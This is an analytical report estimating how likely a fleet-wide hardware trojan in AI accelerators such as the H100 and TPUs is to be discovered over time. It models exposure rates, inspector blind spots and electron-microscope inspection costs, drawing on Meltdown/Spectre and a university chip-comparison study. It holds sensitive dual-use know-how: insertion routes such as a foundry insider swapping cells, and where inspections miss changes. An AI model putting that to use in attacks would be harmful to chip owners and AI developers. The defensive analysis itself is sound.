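# How likely a hardware trojan in millions of AI accelerators is to be discovered over time

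## What a fleet-wide trojan is and who might find it

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry made during design, manufacture or packaging. Most trojans have a trigger and a payload, the terms used by Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*. The trigger activates when a rare condition occurs inside the chip, such as a particular value or sequence of events. The payload may then leak secret data, corrupt a calculation or stop the chip. Until the trigger activates, the chip can behave normally. Factory tests are poor at catching trojans because engineers write them to find manufacturing defects, not extra functions that almost never run.

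An accelerator is a chip, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, that does the bulk of the computation in training and running AI models. All accelerators of the same chip model share a design, which a factory prints onto silicon using a set of patterns called masks. A trojan in that design or those masks is fleet-wide, meaning that every chip of that model has it. This gives the attacker access to many systems, but it also means that every customer has a chip they could examine for the trojan.

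### From design to data center

Chip designers start from requirements for speed, memory and power, work out an abstract description of the logic, and use design software to turn it into a physical blueprint. For a leading accelerator this takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the policy think tank IAPS. The blueprint is a layout file, often in GDSII format, that gives the position and shape of every transistor and wire. Much of it consists of standard cells, small ready-made logic circuits that designers place millions of times.

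Several companies usually contribute to an accelerator's design. Designers license some blocks from outside vendors. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, Google sets the high-level architecture of its TPU, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) names MediaTek as another co-developer of Google's Ironwood TPU. A trojan could enter during design through an employee, a design partner, a licensed block or compromised software.

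The designer then sends the layout file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC makes nearly all leading accelerators, mostly in Taiwan. Mask makers turn each layer of the layout into a mask, which works like a stencil, except that its shapes differ slightly from the intended ones to compensate for the way light bends. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) treats the hand-off from designer to foundry as the most concerning weak point. Someone could intercept the file, break into the foundry's storage, or work at the foundry and have access to intermediate files. In the paper's threat model, a single person could substitute one standard cell for another, and the rest of the staff would unknowingly manufacture the altered chip.

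At the foundry, machines shine ultraviolet light through the masks onto a 300 mm silicon wafer and build up the circuit in hundreds of steps. Some steps add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to control the silicon's electrical behavior. A rogue process engineer could tamper with the doping without changing the visible shapes. Workers at a packaging plant then cut the wafer into individual circuits, called dies, test them, and mount each good one beside stacks of memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. A finished accelerator thus contains silicon from more than one manufacturer. After final tests, server makers and cloud companies install the packages in data centers. Someone could swap or alter individual units at any point during this last stage.

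Knechtel and colleagues ran a contest to test how practical the foundry route is. Four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, spent an estimated 3,240 hours hardening layouts for a 7 nm process, and three attackers spent about 1,080 hours trying to insert trojans. Even the best-defended layouts still had some exploitable weakness. The contest used layout files rather than manufactured chips, and the organizers told the attackers which registers held sensitive data and what timing limits applied, which a real intruder might have to work out alone. The results are fair evidence that a skilled insider could fit a trojan into a modern layout, but they provide little evidence of how often anyone tries.

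The point of entry decides which chips carry the trojan, and also whether a comparison with the layout file could reveal it.

| Point of entry | Who has access | Chips affected | Does the die differ from the designer's layout file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, licensed blocks, design software | Designer's staff, partners, suppliers | Every chip of the model | No, the file contains the trojan too |
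| Layout file after hand-off | Interceptor, foundry staff | Every chip from the resulting masks | Yes |
| One physical mask | Mask maker, foundry staff | Every die printed through that mask | Yes |
| Wafer processing | Process engineers | The batches they treat, or all if the recipe changes | In doping, perhaps not in shape |
| Packaging and delivery | Assembly staff, suppliers, shippers | Usually selected units or batches | Often not, if the change is outside the main die |

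### One change, millions of copies

The main die of Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimeters, according to the company's specifications. A lithography machine can expose at most about 858 square millimeters at once, so it prints one H100 die per exposure and repeats the exposure roughly sixty times across the wafer. Any feature on the mask appears at the same spot on every die printed through it, on that wafer and later ones. A foundry making a product in high volume may use several copies of a mask set. Altering the design file used to make the masks would spread the trojan to all the copies, whereas damage to one physical mask would affect only the dies printed through it.

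An inspector looking for a fleet-wide trojan can examine any chip, because every chip contains it. If an attacker had instead doctored 1,000 chips out of 4 million, for example by intercepting shipments, a randomly chosen chip would have a one in 4,000 chance of being doctored. An inspector would then have to open about 2,800 chips for an even chance of including at least one doctored chip. That isn't feasible with today's methods, because high-resolution inspection generally destroys the chip.

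But having many chips to inspect helps much less than it first appears, because the same copying defeats the easiest test, which is to compare chips and look for one that differs. If they all share the trojan, they all match. The inspector needs an outside reference, and Knechtel and colleagues point out that a trusted clean chip is hard to get when the foundry itself is under suspicion. The remaining reference is the layout file, but few people outside the designer and its manufacturing partners ever see it, and it doesn't help if the trojan was there before the hand-off.

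The owner also cannot remove the trojan later. Dorschel and colleagues stress that nobody can patch altered silicon like software, so the trojan can stay effective for as long as the chip is in use. Somebody might find it during that time.

### The size of the fleet

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by the end of 2025, about half of them from Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The total is certainly higher now. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. These figures count delivered chips, some of which may not be installed yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also does not subtract retired chips, though the effect is probably small because most of the stock is recent. Its estimates for individual chip models are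 typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

The reach of a fleet-wide trojan depends on how many chips share one die design. Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the H200, use the same main die and differ mainly in memory. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for the pair add up to about 3.6 million by the end of 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later put the total for this generation, called Hopper, at 4 million through October 2025, and the total for the next, Blackwell, at 3 million, both excluding China. Each Blackwell package contains two large dies, so those 3 million GPUs contain 6 million dies to examine. These dies come from more than one mask set, because the B300 version has a different logic die from the B200. A trojan in the B200's masks would be confined to the B200, but one hidden in a block of the design that engineers reuse could pass from one generation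 to the next.

| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Main dies per package | 1 | 2 |
| Silicon area | 814 mm² | about 1,600 mm² |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion |
| First shipments | late 2022 | late 2024 |

Epoch AI estimates that such chips probably stay in service for three to six years. They are used to train frontier models for less time. For Nvidia's V100 and later designs, the median time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5. An attacker who wants to interfere with the most advanced models therefore has less time than one who is willing to target any working data center.

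Access to the chips is uneven too. Nvidia sells its GPUs widely, and Huang's figures imply an average price of about $25,000 for a Hopper, which a well-funded laboratory can afford to destroy. Google has kept most of its TPUs in its own data centers, so an outsider would find it harder to get one to open, however many existed.

### Four kinds of inspector

University laboratories have a purchased or donated chip and, if the designer cooperates, its layout file. They look for places where the silicon differs from the file, usually by opening and thinning the die and imaging it with a scanning electron microscope (SEM). Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports one such comparison from 2023, and Max-Planck-Gesellschaft's *Chips unter Kontrolle?* describes a team at one of its institutes that opens chips for this purpose.

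Commercial teardown firms work from a purchased chip, normally without a layout file. Their analysts want to know who made the chip, what process was used, what it cost to make and perhaps whose patents it uses, so they would find a trojan only by accident.

Officials in government programs have the legal power to question a supplier, demand documents and, in some cases, obtain design data that no private buyer would see. They look for tampering and for features that would let another state spy on a chip or disable it.

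Failure-analysis laboratories examine broken chips, and those that work for the manufacturer can often also consult the layout file. Their engineers look for the physical cause of one fault and have little reason to keep looking once they find it.

Only the university and government inspectors look for malicious changes. The other two groups may well see more chips, but a person can photograph a trojan without noticing it, particularly on a chip with 80 billion transistors.

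### Discovery and exposure

A trojan is discovered when an inspector recognizes it, whether or not the inspector tells anyone. It is exposed when the people who use the chips learn of it from evidence that others accept. The exposure rate, λ, is the chance per year that a still-hidden trojan is exposed.

An inspector who finds a trojan may not recognize it. Commercial chips contain undocumented circuits for testing, debugging and other purposes, and a circuit's purpose cannot be determined from its shape. The inspector may ask the manufacturer about an unexplained block, receive a plausible answer and drop the matter. If the block was a trojan, it remains undiscovered.

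A real discovery can also stay private. An intelligence agency might keep quiet to protect its methods, to watch the attacker or to use the trojan itself. A manufacturer might fear lawsuits and lost sales, and a contract laboratory might be bound to secrecy by its client. Even if the inspector goes public, other experts might reject the evidence, leaving the trojan unexposed. The difference between discovery and public exposure matters because an attacker's plans can fail at either point. If the target's government knows about the trojan and quietly takes precautions, the attacker loses the advantage, but every other owner of the chip remains at risk.

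A defector or a leaked document could also reveal a trojan that no inspector had noticed. If the trojan is in every chip of a given model, any capable laboratory that knows the model and the trojan's location on the die can buy a chip and check. A claim about a few altered chips is much harder to verify, because the accuser may hold the only examples.

### The public record in December 2026

As of December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a trojan in a deployed accelerator. Recent news about insecure AI hardware concerns other problems. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) discusses counterfeit chips, attacks that bypass server firmware, and a University of Toronto experiment in which flipping a single bit in GPU memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The experiment exploited a weakness of ordinary memory rather than a planted one. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots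 provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, October 2026) reports research on hacking the hardware that runs major AI models, but a successful hack is not evidence that someone built a trojan into the chip.

The lack of any known trojan of this kind is only weak evidence that none exists. Customers have had Hopper chips for little more than four years and Blackwell chips for about two. The public chip images and layouts that Dorschel and colleagues analyzed stop at the 28 nm generation, whereas Google's Ironwood is made on TSMC's N3P process, which is several generations finer.

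## How the chance of exposure grows with chips, inspectors and years

Four years without a known trojan in Nvidia's Hopper chips is reassuring only to the extent that many laboratories have searched the chips thoroughly. The chance of discovery is simplest to calculate for an inspector who draws chips from a batch in which somebody may have tampered with a few.

### Drawing a sample

Suppose a batch holds N chips, a of them carry a trojan, and an inspector destroys and examines t chips picked at random. The first pick is clean with probability (N − a)/N. If it is clean, the second pick is clean with probability (N − a − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying t such fractions gives the chance that the whole sample is clean. Subtracting that product from one gives the chance that the sample contains at least one doctored chip:

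P = 1 − C(N − a, t) / C(N, t)

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t chips from N. The result can be approximated more simply. If the inspector destroys a fraction f of the batch, each doctored chip escapes with probability 1 − f, so all a of them escape with probability of approximately (1 − f)^a.

*TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015), a proposal for chips that check their own calculations, applies this reasoning to example batches. It assumes that opening a doctored chip always reveals the trojan, and gives the share of a batch that an inspector must destroy for a 99% chance of finding at least one doctored chip. Two of the percentages are slightly too low.

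| Chips in batch | Chips with the trojan | Share to destroy, according to Wu and colleagues | Share to destroy, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 8% | 8.8% (about 8,800 chips) |
| 10,000 | 5 | 58% | 60.2% (about 6,020 chips) |
| 10,000 | 1 | 99% | 99% (9,900 chips) |

Destroying 8% of the large batch would give a 98.5% chance, and destroying 58% of the smaller batch with five doctored chips would give 98.7%, so the errors are harmless. Both batches have 0.05% of their chips doctored, and although the larger batch is ten times the size, the inspector has to open only about 50% more chips. At that proportion, a 99% chance never requires opening more than about 9,200 chips, however large the batch. In the earlier example of 1,000 doctored chips among 4 million, it would require opening about 18,400.

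Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* that an attacker at the foundry would have to pay for this protection, because doctoring only some of the chips takes a separate mask. They expect a foundry to do this only if the gain outweighs the cost, and give smart cards for bank logins as an example.

A fleet-wide trojan needs no second set of masks, but it loses the protection of having clean chips in the fleet. Since a = N, every chip contains the trojan, and P is 1 once the inspector opens a single chip. Wu and colleagues therefore call destructive inspection ideal for trojans that affect all the chips in a batch.

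But P is only the chance that the inspector examines a doctored chip. Assuming that opening the chip always reveals its trojan may be reasonable for a small circuit, but not for an accelerator. Reverse-engineering a recent chip with billions of transistors may take years, according to *Design for Assurance* (2023), a paper on finding trojans in licensed design blocks. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019) calls comprehensive inspection of a finished chip infeasible.

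Tests that leave the chip intact also miss some trojans. Measurements of power or timing work best on trojans with many logic gates, while feeding the chip test inputs works best on trojans with simple triggers. Trippel and colleagues warn that using both is still not enough, because researchers have shown that a trojan can be both small and hard to trigger. Ashok and colleagues photographed the magnetic fields above a working chip and could detect triggers down to 0.5% of the total logic. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, that would be 400 million transistors, but Ashok and colleagues expect most useful trojans to need only something like a comparator or a few registers.

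If inspectors have an independent chance r of recognizing the trojan in each chip they open, their chance of recognizing it in at least one of t chips is 1 − (1 − r)^t. But a laboratory that repeats the same procedure on a second copy of the same die will mostly get the same result, so those chances are not independent.

### From one chip to a yearly rate

Inspections happen over years, and people with different skills and motives carry them out. The exposure rate λ adds up their contributions:

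λ = Σ (n × s × r × p) + c × F

The sum runs over all inspectors. For each one, n is the number of inspections per year, s is the share of the circuit examined, r is the chance of recognizing the trojan if the examined part contains it, and p is the chance of publishing evidence that others accept. In the last term, F is the number of chips in service and c is the yearly chance, per chip, that a breakdown or an accidental activation leads to exposure.

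Because the factors multiply, an inspector with one very low factor adds almost nothing to the chance of exposure. For a teardown firm, the low factor is probably r, and for a secretive intelligence agency it is p.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI agents, uses a similar formula. It multiplies a reporting probability, a catch rate and a factor for the quality of the evidence to get the chance that an audit finds and reports a fault. The formula has no penalty for false alarms, so an auditor could get a perfect score by flagging everything. In the chip model, s and r also have no penalty for false alarms. The factor p offers some protection, because other experts would soon stop believing a laboratory that kept reporting nonexistent trojans.

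To get from λ to a probability, divide the years into very short intervals. In an interval of length dt, a trojan that is still hidden stays hidden with probability 1 − λdt. Multiplying these probabilities over T years gives exp(−λT) when λ is constant, so the chance of exposure within T years is

1 − exp(−λT)

The average time until exposure is 1/λ.

This example uses assumed numbers that make the arithmetic easy: 20 independent inspections a year, each with a 1% chance of exposing the trojan. That 1% could come from an inspection that covers a tenth of the circuit, with a one-in-five chance of recognizing a trojan there and an even chance of leading to a convincing publication. Without the fleet term, λ is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 per year, so the chance of exposure within five years is 1 − exp(−0.2 × 5), or 63%. Calculating it as 100 separate trials at 1% gives practically the same answer.

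Nobody has measured λ for hardware trojans. The nearest data come from software, where the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 undisclosed vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016. They had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, according to Federal Times (2017), and 40% were still unknown to the public. Other people independently found about 5.7% of them per year, according to the Black Hat slides *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*.

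These two figures don't fit a single constant rate. An average life of 6.9 years would mean λ = 0.145 and a 52% chance of exposure in five years, whereas 5.7% a year compounds to only 25%. According to the slides, the rediscovery figure can change significantly with the time interval examined. Both RAND figures, which are for software, imply a rate below the assumed λ of 0.2. Accelerators are harder to study because researchers may need an electron microscope, so 0.2 is probably too high for them.

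### Shared blind spots

The 63% also assumes that each inspection is an independent chance to find the trojan. Inspectors who use similar methods can share a blind spot, a feature they all miss no matter how many inspections they do. In laboratory work on altered standard cells, Dorschel and colleagues found evidence that comparing SEM images with a layout can leave such a blind spot.

Let b be the chance that the trojan lies in a shared blind spot. The chance of exposure becomes

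(1 − b) × (1 − exp(−λT))

With b = 50% and the same λ of 0.2 for trojans outside the blind spot, the chance of discovery within five years falls from 63% to 32%. The chance never exceeds 50%, however long the inspectors continue.

| Years | No blind spot | 50% chance of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 9% |
| 3 | 45% | 23% |
| 5 | 63% | 32% |
| 10 | 86% | 43% |
| 20 | 98% | 49% |

An average miss rate can hide how often inspectors miss the same trojans. If each inspector misses half of all trojan designs 10% of the time and the other half every time, the average miss rate is 55%. Ten inspectors would all miss a trojan about half the time, but calculating from the average as if their misses were independent would put the chance at about 1 in 400.

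*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, gives the general rule that the chance of two checks both failing is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive when both checks tend to fail on the same cases. For two inspectors in the example, the product is 30% and the covariance adds 20 percentage points.

Software engineers ran into this in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs reliable by having separate teams write several versions. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-launch program without talking to one another. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They kept the 48 programs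 that passed a screening test and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

The failures clustered in parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarizes an older theory by Eckhardt and Lee, which also attributes shared failures to the inputs. If some inputs are hard for everyone, keeping the programmers apart doesn't prevent them from failing on the same ones. A trojan designed to defeat the usual inspection method is a hard input of this kind.

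Still, Ron and colleagues found that combining the programs in threes and letting each trio vote cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Overlapping inspections also help, though less than the same number of independent inspections would.

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* also describes a more extreme case, in a system for cataloging satellites. Two supposedly separate checks imported the same table of constants, so they could never disagree about an error in it. Someone found the errors only by going back to the definitions in the original source. Chip inspectors would be in the same position if they all compared their images with a layout file that already contained the trojan. Adding more laboratories would not help them find it with this comparison, because the images would still match the file.

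Splitting inspections between two methods raises the chance of exposure more than repeating one method. Suppose half of the 20 yearly inspections switch to a second method, which has an independent 50% chance of being unable to detect the trojan. The five-year chance of exposure rises only from 32% to 35%, because each method gets half as many inspections. But the ten-year chance rises from 43% to 53%, and the maximum chance, however many inspections are done, rises from 50% to 75%.

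*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* tries to quantify the diversity of reviewers by giving each pair a factor for shared failures. The factor is 0.90 or 0.70 for pairs with no diversity and 0.05 for the most diverse pair, a value taken from an industrial safety standard. No one has estimated such factors for chip laboratories, so the 50% used above is also only an illustration.

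Inspectors gradually expose the trojans they can see, so those that remain are increasingly likely to be in the blind spot. In the 50% example, if a trojan exists and nobody has exposed it, the chance that it lies in the blind spot rises to 73% after five years and 88% after ten. The chance of exposure in the coming year, averaged over both possibilities, falls from about 10% at the start to 5% after five years and 2% after ten, even though inspection effort stays the same.

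### More chips or more inspectors

The number of chips appears only in the last term of λ. A laboratory needs only one specimen, so its chance of finding the trojan is the same whether the factory made 4 million chips or 8 million.

To compare the two kinds of growth, suppose there are 4 million chips in service, each with a one in 200 million chance per year of exposing the trojan through a failure or accidental activation. Together, they add 0.02 to λ. The chance per chip is another assumption, and evidence on its real value has to come from failed accelerators. In the right-hand column below, the blind spot affects the inspectors but not the failures and accidents.

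| Inspections per year | Chips in service | Exposed in five years, no blind spot | Exposed in five years, 50% chance of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 million | 67% | 38% |
| 20 | 8 million | 70% | 44% |
| 40 | 4 million | 88% | 49% |
| 40 | 8 million | 89% | 54% |

Doubling the inspectors raises the chance of exposure far more than doubling the fleet when there is no blind spot. The difference is smaller when there may be a blind spot, because accidents can reveal a trojan that no inspector's method would. Failures and accidents also raise the chance in the last row above 50%. The two doublings would have the same effect if the yearly chance per chip were one in 20 million, ten times the assumed figure.

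Fleet size probably has an indirect effect too. A chip that sells in the millions turns up on the second-hand market and attracts researchers, which raises n. But a larger fleet doesn't always raise n, since Google could double its TPU fleet without any more chips leaving its data centers.

The model assumes that twice as many inspectors make twice as many finds. Data on bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting software flaws, suggest this is roughly right when the newcomers are different enough from the people already searching. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programs on the platform HackerOne. The number of bugs found grew with the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so doubling the researchers corresponded to about 2.1 times as many bugs. Each individual found a limited number in any one program.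 Their preferred explanation is that every newcomer brings a different mix of skills and habits.

This may not hold for chips. The data compare different programs, and a program with more researchers may simply have more bugs to find. A bounty program also counts many separate bugs, whereas inspectors of an accelerator are looking for one deliberately hidden trojan, and many people could find harmless oddities in the chip without getting any closer to it.

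### Meltdown and Spectre

The formula's biggest weakness is that it assumes λ is constant. Two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, show how much the real rate can change. Both were unintended, so they are an imperfect guide to trojans, but they were present in a very large number of chips and their history is unusually well documented.

A modern processor runs later instructions while it waits for data. Where a program could take one of two paths, the processor predicts which one and continues along it. If the prediction was wrong, or the program wasn't allowed to read the data, the processor discards the result. But the data it accessed can remain in the cache, a small, fast memory, and a program can work out what is there by timing reads from different addresses.

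*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) used this effect to read the operating system's memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second. The related method in *Spectre Attacks* (2018) makes the processor run instructions that would never run if the program executed correctly, which leaks another program's secrets.

Chip designers had introduced these features for speed. *Meltdown and Spectre*, the discoverers' website, lists effectively every Intel processor since 1995 as potentially vulnerable to Meltdown, except the Itanium line and early Atoms. The discoverers had confirmed it only on generations from 2011 onward. If the flaw dates from 1995, it went undiscovered for about 22 years, while anyone with an ordinary computer had an affected chip to examine.

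Researchers came close several times. According to Hackaday (2018), a paper from the early 1990s warned that fetching data into the cache across privilege boundaries was dangerous. Studies of cache leaks followed around 2005, and in 2013 other researchers showed that an ordinary program could learn how the kernel, the operating system's core, was arranged in memory.

According to the Taipei Times (2018), Anders Fogh, a malware researcher in Germany, tried in 2016 to interest colleagues at Graz University of Technology in the idea that a program might read the kernel's memory itself. They thought Intel would surely have noticed such a serious flaw, and spent little time on it. In April 2017 Jann Horn of Google found both Meltdown and Spectre, and on June 1 he told Intel, AMD and ARM. Fogh, who did not know this, published a failed attempt at a Meltdown-style attack in July. In late November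 Thomas Prescher of the German firm Cyberus Technology got Fogh's idea to work, and the Graz team succeeded on December 3.

When the Graz team reported the flaw, Intel told them theirs was the fourth report of this new class of attack within months, counting one for Spectre, according to a *Wired* article quoted by Gruber (2018). Paul Kocher, who found Spectre independently of Horn, called the timing "a crazy coincidence" and saw no reason why someone couldn't have made the discovery years earlier.

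Fogh (2018), in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, gives a more convincing explanation. Researchers build on the same published work, so they tend to reach the same open problems at about the same time. By the end of 2016 they had studied the cache, speculative execution and the processor's handling of forbidden reads, and Meltdown was what Fogh calls "a single blind spot on the map." Horn's discovery fits this explanation. According to Fortune (2018), he got the idea by inverting a technique that Felix Wilhelm and others had been testing.

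A rough calculation also counts against coincidence. If the four reports had fallen at random over 22 years, the chance of all four landing within six months of one another would be about one in 20,000.

The discoveries weren't fully independent either. Prescher started from Fogh's blog post. The Graz team grew suspicious because Google, Amazon and Microsoft were putting surprising effort into a software patch the team had written, which turned out to block Meltdown too. In the model, the accumulated research raised r for everybody at about the same time, and the companies' response to a discovery that was still secret then raised it further for anyone who noticed.

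Fogh's account shows how small n can be, even for the world's most widely used processors. He did most of the work in his spare time because, he says, "CPU bugs don't pay the bills." He made more progress in the summer of 2017, partly because his climbing partner was injured and he had more free evenings.

Knowledge at Wharton recounts that Intel disclosed the flaws on January 3, 2018, about nine months after Horn found them and seven months after he reported them, and only after The Register had run a story. During those months, the chipmakers and several large customers knew about the flaws, but almost no one else using the chips did. Researchers usually give manufacturers about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A manufacturer that learned of a trojan might ask for much longer, because no software update can remove a malicious circuit.

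An accelerator trojan could be harder to find than these flaws in some ways and easier in others. Finding Meltdown took a home computer and a lot of knowledge, but no laboratory. Its discoverers were studying features that every processor designer knew about, whereas an attacker would choose a trigger that normal use and casual experiments are unlikely to set off. These differences suggest a lower λ for the trojan. But a trojan inserted at the foundry makes the die differ from the designer's layout file, which someone with the file might notice. Intel's processors had no such discrepancy, because the flaw was in the design.

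### Why the rate rises and falls

When λ changes over time, the sum of the yearly rates replaces λT in the formula. Suppose λ is 0.02 for four years, and a new inspection method raises it to 0.5 in the fifth. The sum is then 0.58, and the chance of exposure by the end of the fifth year is 44%, compared with under 10% if λ had stayed at 0.02. Most of the attacker's risk comes in the fifth year, and nothing in the first four years would have warned of the increase.

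One cause of such a jump is the first discovery, after which researchers know where to look. After Meltdown and Spectre, a systematic search had found seven more attacks on processors by November 2018, according to *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2018). Researchers have kept finding such attacks for more than eight years. In September 2026, the research group VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse, which *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as a new variant of Spectre. A confirmed trojan in one accelerator would presumably have a similar effect, because inspectors could recheck other chips and their old images for something specific.

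New tools can have the same effect. Most servers' firmware, the software that starts a machine, is based on open-source code called EDK II. In April 2008 somebody introduced an error into its code for starting a machine over a network. Maintainers revised that code four times, auditors reviewed it and automated testing projects targeted it, but they all missed the error, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (2026). Two AI systems found it in 2026, Google's in May and Anthropic's in early September, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026). Anthropic used an internal research model, according to its own account, *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026).

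Two groups can find the same flaw at almost the same time without a new tool or theory prompting them. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) describes how Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years before Google and a Finnish security firm found it within a few days of each other.

The chance of exposure also depends on how much effort a search takes. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) discusses an argument by the computer scientist Adam Chlipala that a shortage of expert hours protected most software, because the few experts concentrated on the most valuable targets. Automation removes that protection for software, but it can remove only part of it for chips. Software can help to compare images or trace circuits, which would raise s and r, but someone still has to obtain an accelerator, open it and image it. Anthropic's model found the EDK II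 flaw from public source code alone, and no comparable public file exists for a current Nvidia or Google chip.

How long the chance of exposure keeps rising depends on whether searchers keep trying new things. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the discovery of software flaws using an initial discovery rate and a measure of how much harder each flaw is to find than the one before. In the simulation, tools that only make random changes to a program's input stop finding flaws after a few months, while more creative searchers are still finding them ten years later, even when they work more slowly. The model's parameters are assumptions, but the result agrees with the arithmetic of blind spots, which shows that repeating the same inspection eventually adds little to the chance of discovery.

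The exposure rate can also fall because people lose interest. In the HackerOne programs, discoveries peaked within weeks of launch and then declined roughly in proportion to time to the power −0.4. Maillart and colleagues found that each new program drew reports away from the older ones. If attention to accelerators faded at the same pace, the exposure rate after five years would be about half the rate after one. This estimate extrapolates well beyond their data, which covered little more than two years. Accelerators do hold attention only briefly, though. Blackwell followed Hopper after about two years, and an analyst with one expensive slot on an electron microscope is likely to want to examine the newest chip.

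## University laboratories: comparing finished chips with their design files

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) measured how much electron microscope time it took to inspect four small chips and how much the inspections missed. They photographed the cells on each chip and had a program compare the images with the layout file. The researchers came from Ruhr University Bochum, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and UCLouvain in Belgium, and worked with Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. In *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a public talk about the project, Walendy, e7p and Becker said that industry already knew such techniques fairly well, but that comprehensive public case studies were missing.

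### Forty changes in four chips

Thorben Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. These are names for manufacturing generations, with smaller numbers for newer, denser ones. The team therefore had both the finished chips and their layout files. Ruhr University Bochum explains that Moos altered the files because nobody can build a trojan into a finished chip. Comparing an altered file with the original chip produces the same kind of mismatch as a trojan in the chip would. He made ten changes to each chip's file at random positions, and the colleagues who searched for them didn't know where they were or exactly what to look for. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

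Four of the ten changes on each chip represented logic that an attacker could add in the space taken up by filler cells, which only fill the gaps between working cells. The other six represented working cells replaced with different ones. One of the team's slides reverses these numbers, but the results table lists four added and six replaced cells per chip, and a later reanalysis also counts six replacements.

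A chip's transistors lie in its bottom layer, under a stack of metal wiring, so the researchers imaged the chips from the back. They milled and etched away the silicon until the cells were visible, then took several thousand SEM images, which software stitched into one large picture per chip. The pictures were difficult to align with the layout files because the view from the back is mirrored and small stitching errors had bent the pictures into slight trapezoids, so shifting and rotating them was not enough.

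The program then cut out every cell and checked it against the design file. If the file showed a filler cell, the program looked for vias, the tiny vertical connections between a cell and the wiring above it, which appear as bright dots. Working cells have vias, so finding them in a supposed filler cell was suspicious. If the file showed a working cell, the program compared it with another cell on the same chip that had the same label, and flagged it if the two looked different.

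| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.089 mm² | 1.848 mm² | 1.052 mm² | 0.962 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

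The program found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Six replacements are too few to measure a detection rate well, and finding three of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 88%.

There were 517 false alarms, or one for every 6,600 cells. Debris or dust caused 161 of them. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells. But the 90 nm chip had 136 false alarms and the 65 nm chip had only six, so the number did not rise steadily as features shrank. The condition of the sample and the quality of the images apparently matter at least as much as the manufacturing generation.

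The program needed only the cells' positions, labels and appearance in the images. A designer could therefore let a university check its chip without handing over the complete layout. However, inspecting the bottom layer would not reveal a change made only in the wiring above it.

### The same inspection on an accelerator

The main die of an H100 is 814 square millimeters, about 846 times the area examined on the 28 nm chip. At the same rates, examining the whole die would take roughly 30,000 microscope hours, or about three and a half years on one microscope running day and night, and would produce roughly 300,000 false alarms. If a person needed one minute to check each alarm, that would add 5,000 hours.

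This is an extrapolation from a chip smaller than a fingernail, and it changes a lot with the choice of starting point:

| Run scaled up to 814 mm² | Microscope hours | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 13,000 | 53,000 |
| 65 nm | 10,000 | 2,600 |
| 40 nm | 41,000 | 12,000 |
| 28 nm | 30,000 | 300,000 |

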